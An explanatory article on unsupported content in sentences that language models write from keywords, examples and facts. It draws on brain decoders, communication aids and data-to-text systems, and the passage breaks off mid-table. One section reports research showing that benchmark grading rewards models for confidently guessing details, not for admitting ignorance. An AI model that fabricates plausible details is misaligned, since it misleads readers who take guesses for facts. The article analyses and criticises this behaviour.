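# Language models as decoders of sparse cues: unsupported content in sentences written from keywords, examples and facts

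## The task and why its input leaves the sentence open

In keyword-to-sentence generation, a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which) writes one fluent sentence from some keywords, often with a few example sentences and recorded facts as well. This input seldom determines the whole sentence. The model fills in the rest using patterns from its training text, and a reader who sees only the result cannot tell which parts came from the input and which the model added.

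Each keyword, example or fact in the input is a *cue*. The cues come from a *source* that the model does not see, which may be a sentence someone read, a remark someone wanted to make, or an event. Several different sentences usually fit the same cues equally well. The output is then *underdetermined*, meaning that nothing in the input shows which sentence matches the source.

### Where the task occurs

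Researchers who decode language from brain signals took up the task because whole sentences are hard to recover without surgery. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* describes a decoder that picked the right word 20% of the time from a vocabulary of 50. Strings of such words often had no clear meaning, and the suggested remedy was to feed them to a language model. In *SENSE*, Murhekar, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system like this, using scalp recordings of brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) from six people looking at images. A small network chose the 15 most likely words from a list of 1,210. An off-the-shelf language model then turned those words, plus a guess at the main object in the image, into a caption of 8 to 20 words. GPT-5 graded one of the better versions 4.75 for fluency and 1.40 for adequacy, which is how much of the intended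 meaning comes across.

The same problem arises in communication aids, where the user is cooperative. In *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC*, Mao, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype with people who have aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. The user enters two to four keywords and chooses among three finished sentences. One participant wanted to ask a colleague about buying a ticket and entered "employee, date, theater". One suggestion was "Is the employee scheduled to work at the theater today?" This reflects all three keywords but isn't the question she wanted to ask. Other aids give the model more context. KWickChat, which *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) describes, adds details about the user and the conversation partner's side of the dialogue.

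Software that describes data in prose starts from *relational facts*, or triples, which have the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Ada, born in, London). Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) compared models on datasets of triples in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*. In one of these datasets, the WebNLG benchmark, each input contains one to seven triples.

Restoring compressed text is another example of this task. Zou, Tong and Li (2026), in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, deleted part of a news article to save space and had a language model rebuild the original from what remained. In one BBC article, the model rebuilt "general election" as "general Kennedy".

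These settings differ in who can catch a mistake. The user of a communication aid knows what she meant and can reject all three suggestions. If an archive keeps only the compressed text, no one can check the restoration against the original. A person who depends on a brain decoder may have no way to object except through the decoder itself.

### An invented example

Real inputs are messy, so an invented one serves better to show what each kind of cue contributes.

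- Keywords: win, medal, later, serve, president
- Retrieved example: "He won a gold medal in 1948 and later served as mayor."
- Relational fact: (person, member of, rowing club)
- Output: "She won a gold medal in 1948 and later served as president of the rowing club."

The keywords indicate the subject matter and little else. They carry no grammar, so they do not specify who did what to whom, or even whether it happened. "He won a medal and later served as bodyguard to the president" and "She never won a medal but later served as president" both fit all five keywords, and both are consistent with membership of a rowing club.

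A *retrieved example* is a sentence that a search retrieves from a collection because it resembles the keywords. It shows the model the usual order of sentences with such words: the victory first, then "and later served as", then an office. But it is about somebody else. Because the search used only the keywords, the example cannot add any information about the source beyond what was in the keywords, unless the collection contains the source itself.

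The triple is the most exact of the cues because it specifies a relation and its direction. It establishes only membership of a rowing club.

The *evidence* is the set of cues that the model may treat as information about the source. Here, the keywords and the triple are evidence, while the retrieved example counts only as a pattern. Under this definition, four details of the output have no support.

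| Words in the output | Where they come from | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|---|
| "She" | The model's own habits; the retrieved example has "he" | Nothing about gender |
| "gold" | Copied from the retrieved example | A medal of some kind |
| "1948" | Copied from the retrieved example | No date at all |
| "president of the rowing club" | The keyword "president" joined to the club in the triple | A president of something, and membership of the club |

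The error in the last row is the easiest to overlook, because both halves of the phrase come from the evidence and the model has added only the word "of" between them. But that word adds a claim the evidence doesn't support, since the person might have been president of a bank and rowed at weekends.

### What decides the open parts

A standard formula from probability theory, Bayes' rule, shows how a decoder should weigh the candidates:

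P(sentence | cues) ∝ P(cues | sentence) × P(sentence)

The left side is the probability that a sentence is the right one, given the cues. P(cues | sentence) is the fit to the cues, meaning the probability of exactly these cues if that sentence were their source. P(sentence) is the *language prior*, the probability of the sentence before any cues are known. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the formula omits a constant that is the same for every candidate and so does not change their order.

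Brain decoding took the formula from speech recognition, as *Brain-to-text* describes, and some decoders apply it quite literally. *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* (Antonello, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used scans of people listening to podcast stories. In its decoder, a language model proposes continuations for several unfinished sentences. A second model, which predicts brain activity from text, computes how well each continuation would explain the recorded scan. The decoder keeps the best few and repeats the process for the next words, because it can't score every possible sentence.

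Suppose two candidate sentences differ in a single word, one with "gold" and the other with "silver". Both would have produced the same keywords and the same triple, so they fit the cues equally well, and the cues don't change the odds between them. If the odds under the language prior are four to one for gold, the final odds are still four to one. The prior alone also determines the pronoun, the year and any other choice the cues leave open.

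A chat model given keywords produces a probability for each next word directly, without multiplying separate numbers for the prior and the fit to the cues. The formula still describes a well-judged answer, and it shows how the retrieved example affects the output. The example makes "gold" and "1948" more likely by shifting the prior, while the fit to the cues stays the same.

### How much is missing

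The invented example uses five keywords from a fixed list of 100, following the brain decoder in *Brain-CLIPLM* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). *Brain-CLIPLM* also estimates how much less information the keywords carry than the sentence. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so picking one word from a list of 100 takes log2(100), or about 6.64 bits. Five keywords in order therefore carry at most 5 × 6.64 = 33.2 bits, and a sentence of twenty words from the same list carries up to 132.9. The difference is about 99.7 bits, so on this count every list of keywords would be compatible with about 10^30 different strings of twenty words.

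The count is rough, and Yang and colleagues treat the figures as proxies for the difficulty of the target. They put the sentence at "at least" 132.9 bits because real sentences draw on far more than 100 words. A larger vocabulary would raise the figure, but 132.9 bits is the maximum for the 100-word list. The calculation treats all strings as equally likely, and any other assumption gives a lower number. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, such as "medal medal serve later win", and real language is much more predictable. If "as" follows "later served" nine times out of ten, it carries about 0.15 bits there, not 6.64.

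What matters for the task is the uncertainty that remains once the cues are known:

H(sentence | cues) = H(sentence) − I(sentence; cues)

H stands for entropy, the average number of bits needed to pin something down, and I for the information that the cues carry about the sentence. The result is not determined by the length of the sentence or the number of missing words. For example, Zou and colleagues cut articles to half their characters in two ways and counted how many names and similar items the language model could restore. One method mostly stripped spaces and vowels, so that "documentation" became "dcmnttn". It left only 13.5% of the names intact, but the model restored 73.1% of the damaged ones. The other method removed whole words. It left 61.6% of the names in place, but the model recovered only 32.3% of the deleted ones. A word without its vowels still narrows the options to one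 or two, whereas a missing name could have been almost any name.

Antonello and colleagues measure something close to this remaining uncertainty for brain scans. They rank the true text among a large set of distractors by how well each would explain the scan, then take the base-2 logarithm of its rank. Identifying a true text ranked eighth would take three more bits of information, while one ranked first would need none. The ranking uses only the fit to the scan, so a strong language prior cannot make the result look better.

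For the rowing-club sentence, the remainder may be quite small. Choosing between "he" and "she" takes at most one bit, choosing among gold, silver and bronze takes about 1.6, and choosing a year takes five if 32 years are equally plausible. Together the three details account for fewer than eight of the 99.7 bits, but a reader would take each one for a fact about a person. Predictability shrinks the gap mainly by accounting for articles, prepositions and stock phrases, which nobody would have disputed. Names, numbers and dates are much harder to predict, and the keywords tend to lack them. Yang and colleagues exclude numbers, month names and personal names from their list, so "1948" could not have been a keyword.

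The model's confidence also does not reliably show what the input leaves open. If "gold" almost always follows "won a" in its training text, the model will give "gold" a high probability even if many of the actual sources were about bronze.

### Elaboration, distortion and omission

*Unsupported content* is anything the sentence asserts that does not follow from the evidence, whether or not it is true. Most of the unsupported content in the invented example is *elaboration*, a plausible addition that contradicts no cue, such as "gold" or "1948". A *distortion* uses a cue but gets its name, number or relation wrong, as "president of the sailing club" would. An *omission* leaves out a cue, as "She won a medal and later served as president" leaves out the club.

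Priyanka and colleagues sorted the errors of two systems in much the same way. They separated altered names and values from wrong or reversed relations, both of which are distortions in the sense used here. Distortion and elaboration are sometimes hard to tell apart. In one of their cases, a model rendered the relation "club" in a triple as "plays for". The person may well play for the club, but a coach or a retired player could have the same database entry. Priyanka and colleagues counted this as an unsupported elaboration because the rewording adds meaning that is not in the data. By that standard, changing "member of" to "president of" is also an elaboration.

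*Coverage* is the share of cues that appear in the sentence, and it does not measure whether the sentence's other details are supported. The invented output has complete coverage, because it uses all five keywords and mentions the club, but it also contains four unsupported details.

Support is also different from truth. *Faithfulness* is agreement between a sentence and its evidence, and *factuality* is agreement between the sentence and the world. To separate the two, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine models triples about Czech and Slovak matters, some true, some with the names or dates swapped for wrong ones, and some made up. One input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which is correct but unfaithful to the input. Such corrections seem to be rare in large models. On a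 scale from 1 to 5, the large models averaged 4.94 for faithfulness on true triples and 4.92 on altered ones, so they mostly reproduced the wrong facts they were given.

A decoder's output usually needs to be true to the source rather than to the world. If a person in a scanner reads a false sentence, a good decoder should return that false sentence. Content in the output can be supported by the input or not, and true to the source or not, which gives four cases.

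| | True of the source | False of the source |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the cues** | Correct rendering: "won a medal", and the source has a medal | Faithful rendering of a wrong cue: "rowing club", though the source was about a chess club |
| **Not supported by the cues** | Correct guess: "gold", and the medal was gold | Wrong guess: "1948", though the year was 1956 |

Wrong cues are common enough to treat as a separate case. One participant in the study by Mao and colleagues said that he went to London "to eat". The speech recogniser transcribed "eat" as "Eid", and the model wrote about Eid celebrations in London. In the system of Murhekar and colleagues, the language model always receives fifteen words from the list, but an average caption contains only about five words from it. On average, at least ten of the fifteen are therefore missing from the caption, though a few may be near-synonyms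 of words that it contains.

The result depends on the scoring method when the model guesses correctly or faithfully renders a wrong cue. A check against the cues passes "rowing club", a wrong cue, and fails "gold", a correct guess. A check against the source does the opposite. Definitions of hallucination based on logical entailment match the check against the cues, so they count a guess as hallucination even when it is correct.

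### Why models do not leave a gap

Some additions are hard to avoid. An English sentence needs a tense and usually a subject, and keywords provide neither. Developers have tried to forbid other additions. *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface* (2024) prompts the model to write one sentence from the keywords without additional details. *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* (2025) prompts it to add connective words but no new information, and illustrates this rule by turning the keywords "visit", "parents" and "month" into "I'm finally going to visit my parents next month!" The prompt also specifies an emotion, which might justify "finally" but doesn't explain why the visit is next month rather than last month, or why it isn't a month long.

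Grammar does not explain the addition of "1948", however, since "She won a medal and later served as president" is grammatical without it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for such additions that begins with how models learn. In its first phase of training, a model learns to match the overall distribution of its text. They prove that a model which does this well will produce some falsehoods even if the text contained none. A model that could write only valid statements could also tell valid statements from invalid ones, which is an easier task. Errors in the easier task therefore imply errors in writing, at roughly twice the rate or more. Their main example is birthdays. No pattern connects a person to a date, so 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur only once,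 they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be useless at predicting text.

Later training could teach models restraint, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess scores p points on average and admitting ignorance scores zero, so guessing is better however small p is. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, so that answering is worthwhile only if p is greater than t. With 32 equally plausible years, p is about 0.03. Under the usual grading, the model should still write down a year. With a threshold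 of one half, an error loses a full point, a guess scores about −0.94 on average, and the model should leave the year out.

The proofs do not apply directly to sentences written from keywords. Kalai and colleagues define an error by the prompt and the response alone, and they set aside cases where the answer depends on something hidden from the model, such as a question about phones from a user who meant landlines. A source that the model never sees is also hidden in this sense. The point about incentives requires only that a grader rewards a detail that happens to match the source and penalizes one that does not little or not at all.

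Giving the model more material to consult does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that in systems that search before they answer, guessing is still rewarded when the search finds nothing conclusive. The rowing-club example is more complicated because the search did return a year, from a sentence about another person, and the model only had to copy it.

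## The case for letting the model fill in the sentence

Many builders of these systems consider the added words acceptable. They think the input needs to supply only a few content words, and the language model should add the grammar and the links between them. Yang and colleagues argue for this view at length and base a decoder, Brain-CLIPLM, on it, so their results show to what extent it is correct.

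### Gist, wording and weak signals

Experiments going back to the 1960s show that readers remember the meaning of a sentence better than its wording, and can often rebuild the sentence after they have forgotten the exact words. Yang and colleagues infer that a decoder doesn't need to recover every word either. Nouns, verbs and adjectives carry most of the meaning, so a handful of them might be enough to recover it.

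Their other reason is that the signal is weak. EEG is noisy, and recordings paired with text are scarce and expensive. If a decoder uses this signal to choose one word after another, its errors accumulate over the sentence. A few keywords contain less information to decode. Yang and colleagues estimate 19.9 bits for three keywords and 46.5 for seven, compared with at least 132.9 for a twenty-word sentence. Their semantic compression hypothesis is that EEG may preserve a few content words, in order, even if it doesn't preserve the sentence. They do not claim that the brain stores sentences as lists of keywords, or that the keywords determine a single sentence.

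The memory experiments support this design less directly than they seem to. Someone who remembers the gist of "The nurse called the doctor" remembers who called whom. The keywords "nurse, call, doctor" don't record this, because in the same order they also fit "The nurse got a call from the doctor". Yang and colleagues leave the function words, the fluency and the local relations between words to the language model, but some of those relations are claims about the world, like the "of" in "president of the rowing club". The design therefore doesn't separate content from the brain and form from the model as cleanly as the argument requires.

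### How Brain-CLIPLM writes a sentence

The data are public recordings of 30 people reading sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Brain-CLIPLM processes each sentence in five steps.

1. The eye tracker shows when the reader looked at each word, and the program cuts the EEG recording at those points. Each segment becomes 840 numbers, one for each of eight frequency bands at each of 105 electrodes.
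2. A neural network turns each segment into a vector (a list of numbers that stands for its meaning) and compares it with the vectors of 100 keywords. Training pulls a segment's vector toward the word the person was reading and away from the other 99.
3. The program keeps the three, five or seven matches with the highest confidence and puts them in reading order.
4. A search finds the five sentences in the collection that share the most content words with the keywords, giving rare words more weight.
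5. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a language model from 2023 that Yang and colleagues did not train any further, receives the keywords and the five sentences. A planning prompt tells it to pick out the retrieved sentences that fit the keywords best, to plan a sentence from what they have in common with the keywords, and then to write that one sentence.

For the main score, another program ranks all 300 to 400 sentences in the collection by how similar they are to the output in meaning, rather than word by word. The output counts as a success if the true sentence is among the top five. Blind guessing would succeed 1.3% to 1.7% of the time.

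### What the keywords, the plan and the examples contribute

With three keywords, Brain-CLIPLM put the true sentence in the top five 51.2% of the time. Five keywords raised this to 67.6%, and seven lowered it to 62.3%. A network that decoded the whole sentence directly from EEG reached only 28.4%. Yang and colleagues conclude that EEG carries enough information to decode a short list of keywords but not a full sentence, and that one or two words would capture too little of it.

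The drop from five keywords to seven may also come from how the language model weighted the last two. The program ranks keywords by confidence, so the sixth and seventh have the lowest confidence, but the language model seems to have relied on them about as much as on the others. The extra keywords can't reduce the information available, because a perfect decoder could ignore them.

The comparison with direct decoding also favors the keywords, because the keyword version used retrieved sentences and a planning prompt as well. Yang and colleagues tested the five-keyword version without one or both of these aids, and with different keywords.

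| Input to the language model | True sentence in the top five |
|---|---|
| Decoded keywords only | 38.2% |
| Decoded keywords and retrieved sentences | 48.7% |
| Decoded keywords and planning prompt | 52.3% |
| Decoded keywords and both aids | 67.6% |
| Random keywords and both aids | 12.3% |
| True keywords and both aids | 91.2% |

Without the aids, keywords beat direct decoding by about 10 points rather than 39. Some of the 10-point gap may be due to Llama-2, since the direct decoder was a different model.

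The planning prompt alone added 14 points, which is good evidence for letting the model fill in the sentence. A plan contains no new information about the source, so the model must have made better use of the same five words. In the example Yang and colleagues discuss, planning produced a more detailed and plausible sentence than the keywords alone. They count the added detail as an improvement, although all of it came from the language model.

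The run with random keywords is a *random-cue control*, which replaces the real cues with unrelated ones to show what the model produces without useful input. The model still wrote grammatical sentences, but success fell to 12.3%, so the decoded keywords matter and fluent guessing cannot explain the main result. The control does not test the earlier step, in which the EEG network produces the keywords. Testing that step would require feeding noise into the network, as researchers have done with older systems.

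Even 12.3% is seven to ten times the rate of blind guessing, though luck may explain part of it. If a sentence contains three of the 100 listed words, five words drawn at random from the list will include at least one of those three about 14% of the time.

It is unclear how many of the decoded keywords were right. Yang and colleagues define a measure for this, the share of decoded keywords that occur in the source, but report no value for it. They do report 67.6% for recovering keywords from the 100-word list, the same as the sentence score, and 40.9% for a 50-word list, although choosing among fewer words should be easier. These figures may be sentence scores mislabeled as keyword scores.

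### The true sentence may have been among the examples

In this test, the retrieved examples can add information about the source sentence because the collection contains it. The search covers all the sentences for each reading task, and the scoring program ranks the same set. Yang and colleagues kept the test sentences out of the EEG network's training, but they don't mention removing the source sentence from the search results.

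If most of the keywords are right, the true sentence shares more words with them than nearly any other sentence, so the search will often return it. The planning prompt then directs the model to the retrieved sentence that best fits the keywords. This could explain why the two aids together added 29.4 points, although their separate gains sum to 24.6. If so, the 91.2% for true keywords also partly measures how well the search works.

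The model does not seem to have copied the whole true sentence very often. Brain-CLIPLM scored 8.1 out of 100 on BLEU-3, which measures the overlap of words and short phrases with the true sentence. An exact copy scores 100, so if 8.1 is an average over sentences, at most about 8% of the outputs were exact copies. But a borrowed name or phrase could be enough to move an output closer to the right sentence than to the others.

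The overlap doesn't affect the two results without retrieved sentences, 38.2% and 52.3%. Both are far above chance and support the claim that a few decoded words can point to the right sentence. But it casts doubt on the further rise from 52.3% to 67.6%, and on whether Brain-CLIPLM would do as well on a sentence that isn't in its collection, such as one from a person using a decoder to say something new. Repeating the test with the true sentence removed from each search would show how much of the gain remains.

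### How little a top-five ranking requires

Yang and colleagues prompt Llama-2 to keep unsupported additions to a minimum, but they do not measure whether it does. Their ranking score and the text-overlap scores they report with it compare the output with the source rather than with the keywords, so they cannot show how much the model added.

Getting the ranking right is also much easier than getting the sentence right. Placing the true sentence in the top five of 400 takes log2(400/5), or about 6.3 bits. A single keyword can carry more than that (6.64 bits), and one that occurs in only five of the sentences could be enough. Success therefore provides very little evidence about the roughly 100 bits by which a twenty-word sentence exceeds five keywords.

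One item in this test has the keywords "win, medal, later, serve, president." Its source is about a man who won the Gold Medal of the Royal Astronomical Society in 1892 and later became the society's president. If the model had written "She won a gold medal in 1948 and later served as president of the rowing club," the added word "gold" would be correct, but the person's gender, the year and the organization would be wrong. The sentence might still count as a success, since few other sentences in the collection are likely to combine a medal with a presidency.

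Yang and colleagues state several limits. They tested recovery from a fixed pool of sentences and do not claim to have solved open-ended generation from EEG. They used eye tracking to find where each word began and ended, which would not work for inner speech. Their keyword list contains only common content words. They do not mention the overlap between the retrieved examples and the answers.

### Words without an order

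Brain-CLIPLM keeps its keywords in reading order, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling the Mind's Mosaic*, leave the order to the language model as well. Their decoder, BrainMosaic, treats what a person means as an unordered set of words, so "I eat apples every day" becomes {I, eat, apple, daily}. They cite experiments in which readers understood sentences with some of the words swapped. This works for the apple sentence because only one order makes sense. But {nurse, call, doctor} doesn't show who made the call, so the model will produce whichever version was more common in its training text.

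BrainMosaic fills up to ten word slots by searching for the words closest in meaning to the decoded signal. GPT-4o-mini then writes five candidate sentences from a prompt that lists these words, their probabilities and predicted features of the whole sentence, such as its tone. Li and colleagues tested the decoder on EEG from people reading, listening to or imagining sentences, and on recordings from electrodes inside the brain of one epilepsy patient, who imagined saying everyday Chinese sentences.

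Li and colleagues' main sentence score uses a language model to measure how similar in meaning each candidate is to the source, averaged over the five candidates. A perfect match would score 1. BrainMosaic scored between 0.60 and 0.70 on the six datasets, which should be compared with the scores obtained without the brain signal. When the language model was given words drawn at random from the dataset, the scores were between 0.49 and 0.55. When it was always given the most frequent words, they were between 0.50 and 0.57. Using the brain signal raised the score by 0.07 to 0.13 over this frequent-word baseline, depending on the dataset.

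The score gives an output credit for having the right subject and mood, and also for simply being a sentence. One source was about all the interesting things one can see when scrolling on a phone. BrainMosaic produced "Playing on my phone is a great fun", which Li and colleagues count as capturing the core intent. The output keeps the phone and the enjoyment, but it replaces scrolling with playing and turns a general remark into a personal one.

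They also removed the language model and strung the decoded words together in 50 random orders. Even the best of these strings scored 0.55 for the epilepsy patient, against 0.67 for the finished sentences. The language model had no more information about the source, but it added 0.12 to the score, about as much as the brain signal added over the most frequent words.

The finished sentences often preserved the topic of the patient's message. The 515 sentences in the patient's set were about food, phones, sleep, the toilet or health care. A language model that read BrainMosaic's candidates picked the right topic 61% of the time, compared with 44% for a classifier trained to predict the topic directly from the brain signal and about 27% for chance. For someone who can't speak, telling a carer that the message is about medicine may matter more than the exact wording. But the topic was still wrong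 nearly 40% of the time, and a carer couldn't tell from a fluent sentence whether its topic was right.

### When more words make the sentence worse

Li and colleagues also varied how many predicted words the language model received. The patient's sentences averaged 4.4 content words. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.69 when given about that many predicted words, 0.67 with twice as many, 0.64 with five times as many, and 0.63 with every word that passed a confidence threshold. Two other language models showed the same decline.

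Li and colleagues attribute the decline to redundant or wrong words. The later words are less certain, but the model tends to include them in the sentence anyway. Adding each word's probability to the prompt made almost no difference. Li and colleagues suggest that the models already identify the important words, but then the extra words should have done little harm. More likely, the models can't distinguish doubtful words from good ones and make little use of the probabilities.

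This is a problem for SENSE, the EEG captioning system, because it always gives the model fifteen words, about three times as many as an average caption contains from the same list. Murhekar and colleagues try to deal with this in the prompt, where they tell the model to weigh the words by their scores, drop any that look like garbage, and add no new objects unless the predicted main object or the high-scoring words support them.

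The system's best version did well on word overlap, scoring 31.5 on ROUGE-1 against 30.0 for Thought2Text, an older system whose developers had trained the language model for this task. GPT-5 rated that version 1.40 out of 5 for adequacy and Thought2Text 1.58, so neither conveyed much of what the pictures showed.

The sample captions show how the model fills gaps. For a picture of a single daisy, the EEG stage identified the object as a mushroom, and the model wrote "A white mushroom grows on the forest ground." Another picture shows a man playing the piano in a room with a chandelier. The model received no object label for it, and its words included "piano", "golf", "ball", "black" and "room". It wrote about a billiard table with green felt. A billiard table fits "ball" and "room", but it is the kind of new object that the prompt forbids, and the caption leaves out the piano, the one correct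 clue.

Murhekar and colleagues acknowledge that when the words don't belong together, the model may invent a scene to reconcile them, and that the ability that makes its captions fluent can override the brain signal. They propose replacing the fixed fifteen words with a confidence threshold. The case for letting the model fill in the sentence therefore depends on the few words it receives being right, a condition that supporters don't always state.

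### Receivers that are meant to invent detail

Engineers who design wireless links have a more general version of the argument. An ordinary link tries to deliver an exact copy of the data. In generative semantic communication, which Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose in *AGI-Driven Generative Semantic Communications*, the sender transmits what the receiver needs for a task and a rough outline of the rest. A generative model at the receiving end generates the missing detail. In their online-meeting example, the sender transmits the speaker's face and a map of how far away everything else is, and the receiver's model fills in the colors and textures. The wall behind the speaker may come out a different color without this counting as an error.

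Yuan and colleagues state the aim as an optimization problem:

minimize the data sent, subject to d(ĝ, g) ≤ D and p(ŝ) ≤ P

Here g is the information in the source that the task needs, and ĝ is the same information as extracted from the output. The function d measures the difference between them, which has to stay below a limit D. The whole output is ŝ, and p measures how unnatural it looks, with a limit P. The formula does not compare the rest of the output with the source, so it does not penalize an elaboration that looks natural and leaves the task information unchanged.

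The approach works best when the sender can transmit very little. In a road-monitoring test with the smallest data allowance, its error in the task information was 0.013, compared with 0.052 for conventional image compression. With three times the data, conventional compression was more accurate, at 0.009. This fits the argument about EEG, which is also a very narrow channel.

But the formula protects g only because somebody has chosen g. Yuan and colleagues require the sender's task to be fixed before transmission, and the sender, who has the source, can extract what that task needs. Nobody does this for a brain decoder. The language model receives whichever words the signal happens to reveal from a list that someone drew up for other reasons. Brain-CLIPLM's list has no numbers, for example, so the model would not receive the year 1892, however important it may be to the sentence.

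Invented detail needs checking even when a sender is in control. Maric (2026) warns in *Semantic Communications*, a review of the field, that generative receivers may add details the source never contained. Evaluators should therefore check the output against the transmitted information as well as judging its fluency or visual quality. Maric adds that the field has no single accepted measure of whether the meaning has been preserved. Some systems let an uncertain receiver request more information before it generates anything. A communication aid could also ask its user a question, but a decoder working from an old recording cannot request more information.

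### When there is nothing to recover

In some tasks the model has to invent content because it has no source to draw on. In CommonGen, a widely used benchmark, the model gets a few everyday words and must write a natural sentence that uses all of them. The words don't specify a scene, so the model has to imagine one that fits. The test items come with human-written reference sentences for comparison, but any believable scene is acceptable.

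Sharma and Goldwasser (2025), in *CoLa*, tried to make such sentences more creative. From "cook, grill, meat, shirt, wear", GPT-4o-mini alone wrote that the speaker wore a favorite shirt while cooking and grilling meat for dinner. Then a smaller model, trained as a guide, prompted it for possible scenes, picked one with a father and suggested that he stain his shirt. In the resulting sentence, a dad grills meat for his kids in a funny shirt and gets barbecue sauce on it. Sharma and Goldwasser present this as the more creative sentence, and the elaborations that improve it are the dad, the kids and the sauce.

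The scoring follows the same logic, and neither of its two measures penalizes invented details such as a father. Coverage was 98.3% without the guide and 99.9% with it. GPT-4 also compared each sentence with a human-written one for coherence and creativity, and the model won or tied 51.7% of the time without the guide and 64.7% with it. Sharma and Goldwasser point out that their prompt asked the model for a creative sentence, while the people who wrote the references had no such instruction.

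Suppose the same five words come from a communication aid. The user wants to tell her brother to wear an old shirt when he grills the meat, because the last cook ruined a good one. The sentence about the dad would still cover all five words, and GPT-4 might rate it higher for creativity, but she would have to reject it and try again. If the words came from a brain decoder instead, adding "dad" would attribute to her a thought about her father that she never had.

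## The case for stating only what the evidence supports

Researchers who generate text from data mostly want the model to leave out details that the data don't support. Their systems write weather forecasts, restaurant descriptions and medical reports, and readers assume that every detail comes from the data, even the ones the model guessed. Ji and colleagues warn in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) that unsupported statements can mislead users because they appear fluent. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, adds that people are more likely to take a falsehood seriously if it is well written. On this view, every claim in a sentence must follow from the input, and even a correct guess is a fault because the reader can't distinguish it from a wrong one.

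### Entailment in both directions

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Van Deemter starts from a definition by Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner, in which a text contains a hallucination if the input does not entail the text, and an omission if the text does not entail the input. Suppose the input describes a restaurant as Italian and cheap. In "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", the word "veggie" is a hallucination, while "an Italian restaurant" omits the price.

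When both tests fail, this definition gives the same label to very different texts. "A veggie restaurant" might be true of the place, but "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" contradicts the input. Ji and colleagues separate contradictions from additions that the input neither supports nor rules out, but they don't discuss omissions. Van Deemter combines the two schemes by adding a third test, whether the input entails that the text is false.

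These tests apply only to statements, and a keyword such as "medal" can't be true or false. To apply the scheme to the rowing-club example, someone must first turn the keywords and the triple into a claim, such as "A member of the rowing club won a medal and later served as president." This reading assumes that the win took place and that the winner is the person in the triple, both of which the keywords leave open. Under this reading, the scheme sorts possible outputs as follows.

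| Output | Input entails text | Text entails input | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member of the rowing club won a medal and later served as president. | Yes | Yes | Match |
| A member of the rowing club won a medal. | Yes | No | Too weak (omission) |
| A member of the rowing club won a gold medal and later served as president. | No | Yes | Too strong (hallucination) |
| A member of the rowing club won a gold medal. | No | No | Independent (both faults) |
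| No member of the rowing club has ever won a medal. | No | No | Contradiction |

The output in the original example, "She won a gold medal in 1948 and later served as president of the rowing club", is harder to classify. It contains a hallucination because the input doesn't entail it. If a club can appoint an outsider as president, it also omits her membership. If the president must be a member, the sentence entails the triple, and its only fault is that it says more than the input supports. Deciding between these cases requires background knowledge about clubs that neither the input nor the sentence provides.

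Contradictions depend on background knowledge too. "President of the sailing club" gets the club's name wrong but doesn't contradict the triple, because a person can belong to two clubs. "Norwegian" contradicts "Italian" only because van Deemter's notation gives each restaurant a single cuisine.

### What the definitions leave out

Van Deemter lists several limits of the scheme. It records whether a text adds something but not how much, so a single added adjective and an invented career are classified the same way. It also ignores the topic, so "The cat is on the mat", which is independent of the restaurant data, falls into the same category as "a veggie restaurant". The scheme doesn't measure harm either, and a system that advises doctors would need further distinctions between errors that matter medically and errors that don't.

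Ordinary language is harder to check against data. A temperature above 22°C may or may not justify calling the day warm. A checker that reads idioms literally might also reject "wall-to-wall sunshine" as unsupported by the weather data.

A sentence can pass the test and still leave readers with an unsupported belief, because they also draw conclusions that it doesn't state. If a forecast doesn't mention a hurricane, people assume that none is coming. In an example Van Deemter takes from work on the logic of lying, a man boasts of his permanent job without saying that the company is almost bankrupt. The first sentence in the table matches the input exactly, but many readers would conclude from it that the winner became president of the rowing club.

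Van Deemter says that the full scheme applies only if the task is to express all the information in the input. It is reasonable to require this of text written from a database, but not of a noisy decoder's output. The EEG captioning system SENSE, for example, gives its language model many words that don't belong in the caption. Leaving them out counts as an omission under the scheme, but it improves the caption. For decoders, the first test is the useful one, although it accepts any claim that follows from a wrong cue.

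### How training texts taught models to add

Developers often train models for this task on pairs of a graph (a small set of triples) and a text that describes it. In the largest collections, the texts regularly include information that the graphs lack, because their writers weren't working from the graphs.

Some sentences in GraphNarrative, a collection of 8.7 million pairs of graphs and sentences, contain facts that are missing from their graphs. *Hallucination Mitigation in Natural Language Generation from Large-Scale Open-Domain Knowledge Graphs* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes the software that built the collection. It took sentences from Wikipedia, looked up the people and things they mention in a database called Freebase, and paired each sentence with a graph of the relations that Freebase recorded between them. One sentence describes FlyBack as open-source backup software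 for Linux, based on Git and modeled loosely on Apple's Time Machine. Its graph covers the backup software, Linux and Git, but not Apple or Time Machine. Better matching software would reduce such gaps but not eliminate them, because no database records everything in Wikipedia.

Priyanka and colleagues take their figures for these gaps from *Evaluating and Improving Graph to Text Generation with Large Language Models* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which people counted the entities (named people, places and things) and relations that appeared in each text but not in its graph. Shi and colleagues had earlier made their own count for GraphNarrative, using three annotators and 100 pairs.

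| Collection | Who counted | Unsupported entities per pair | Unsupported relations per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEKGEN | He and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.92 |
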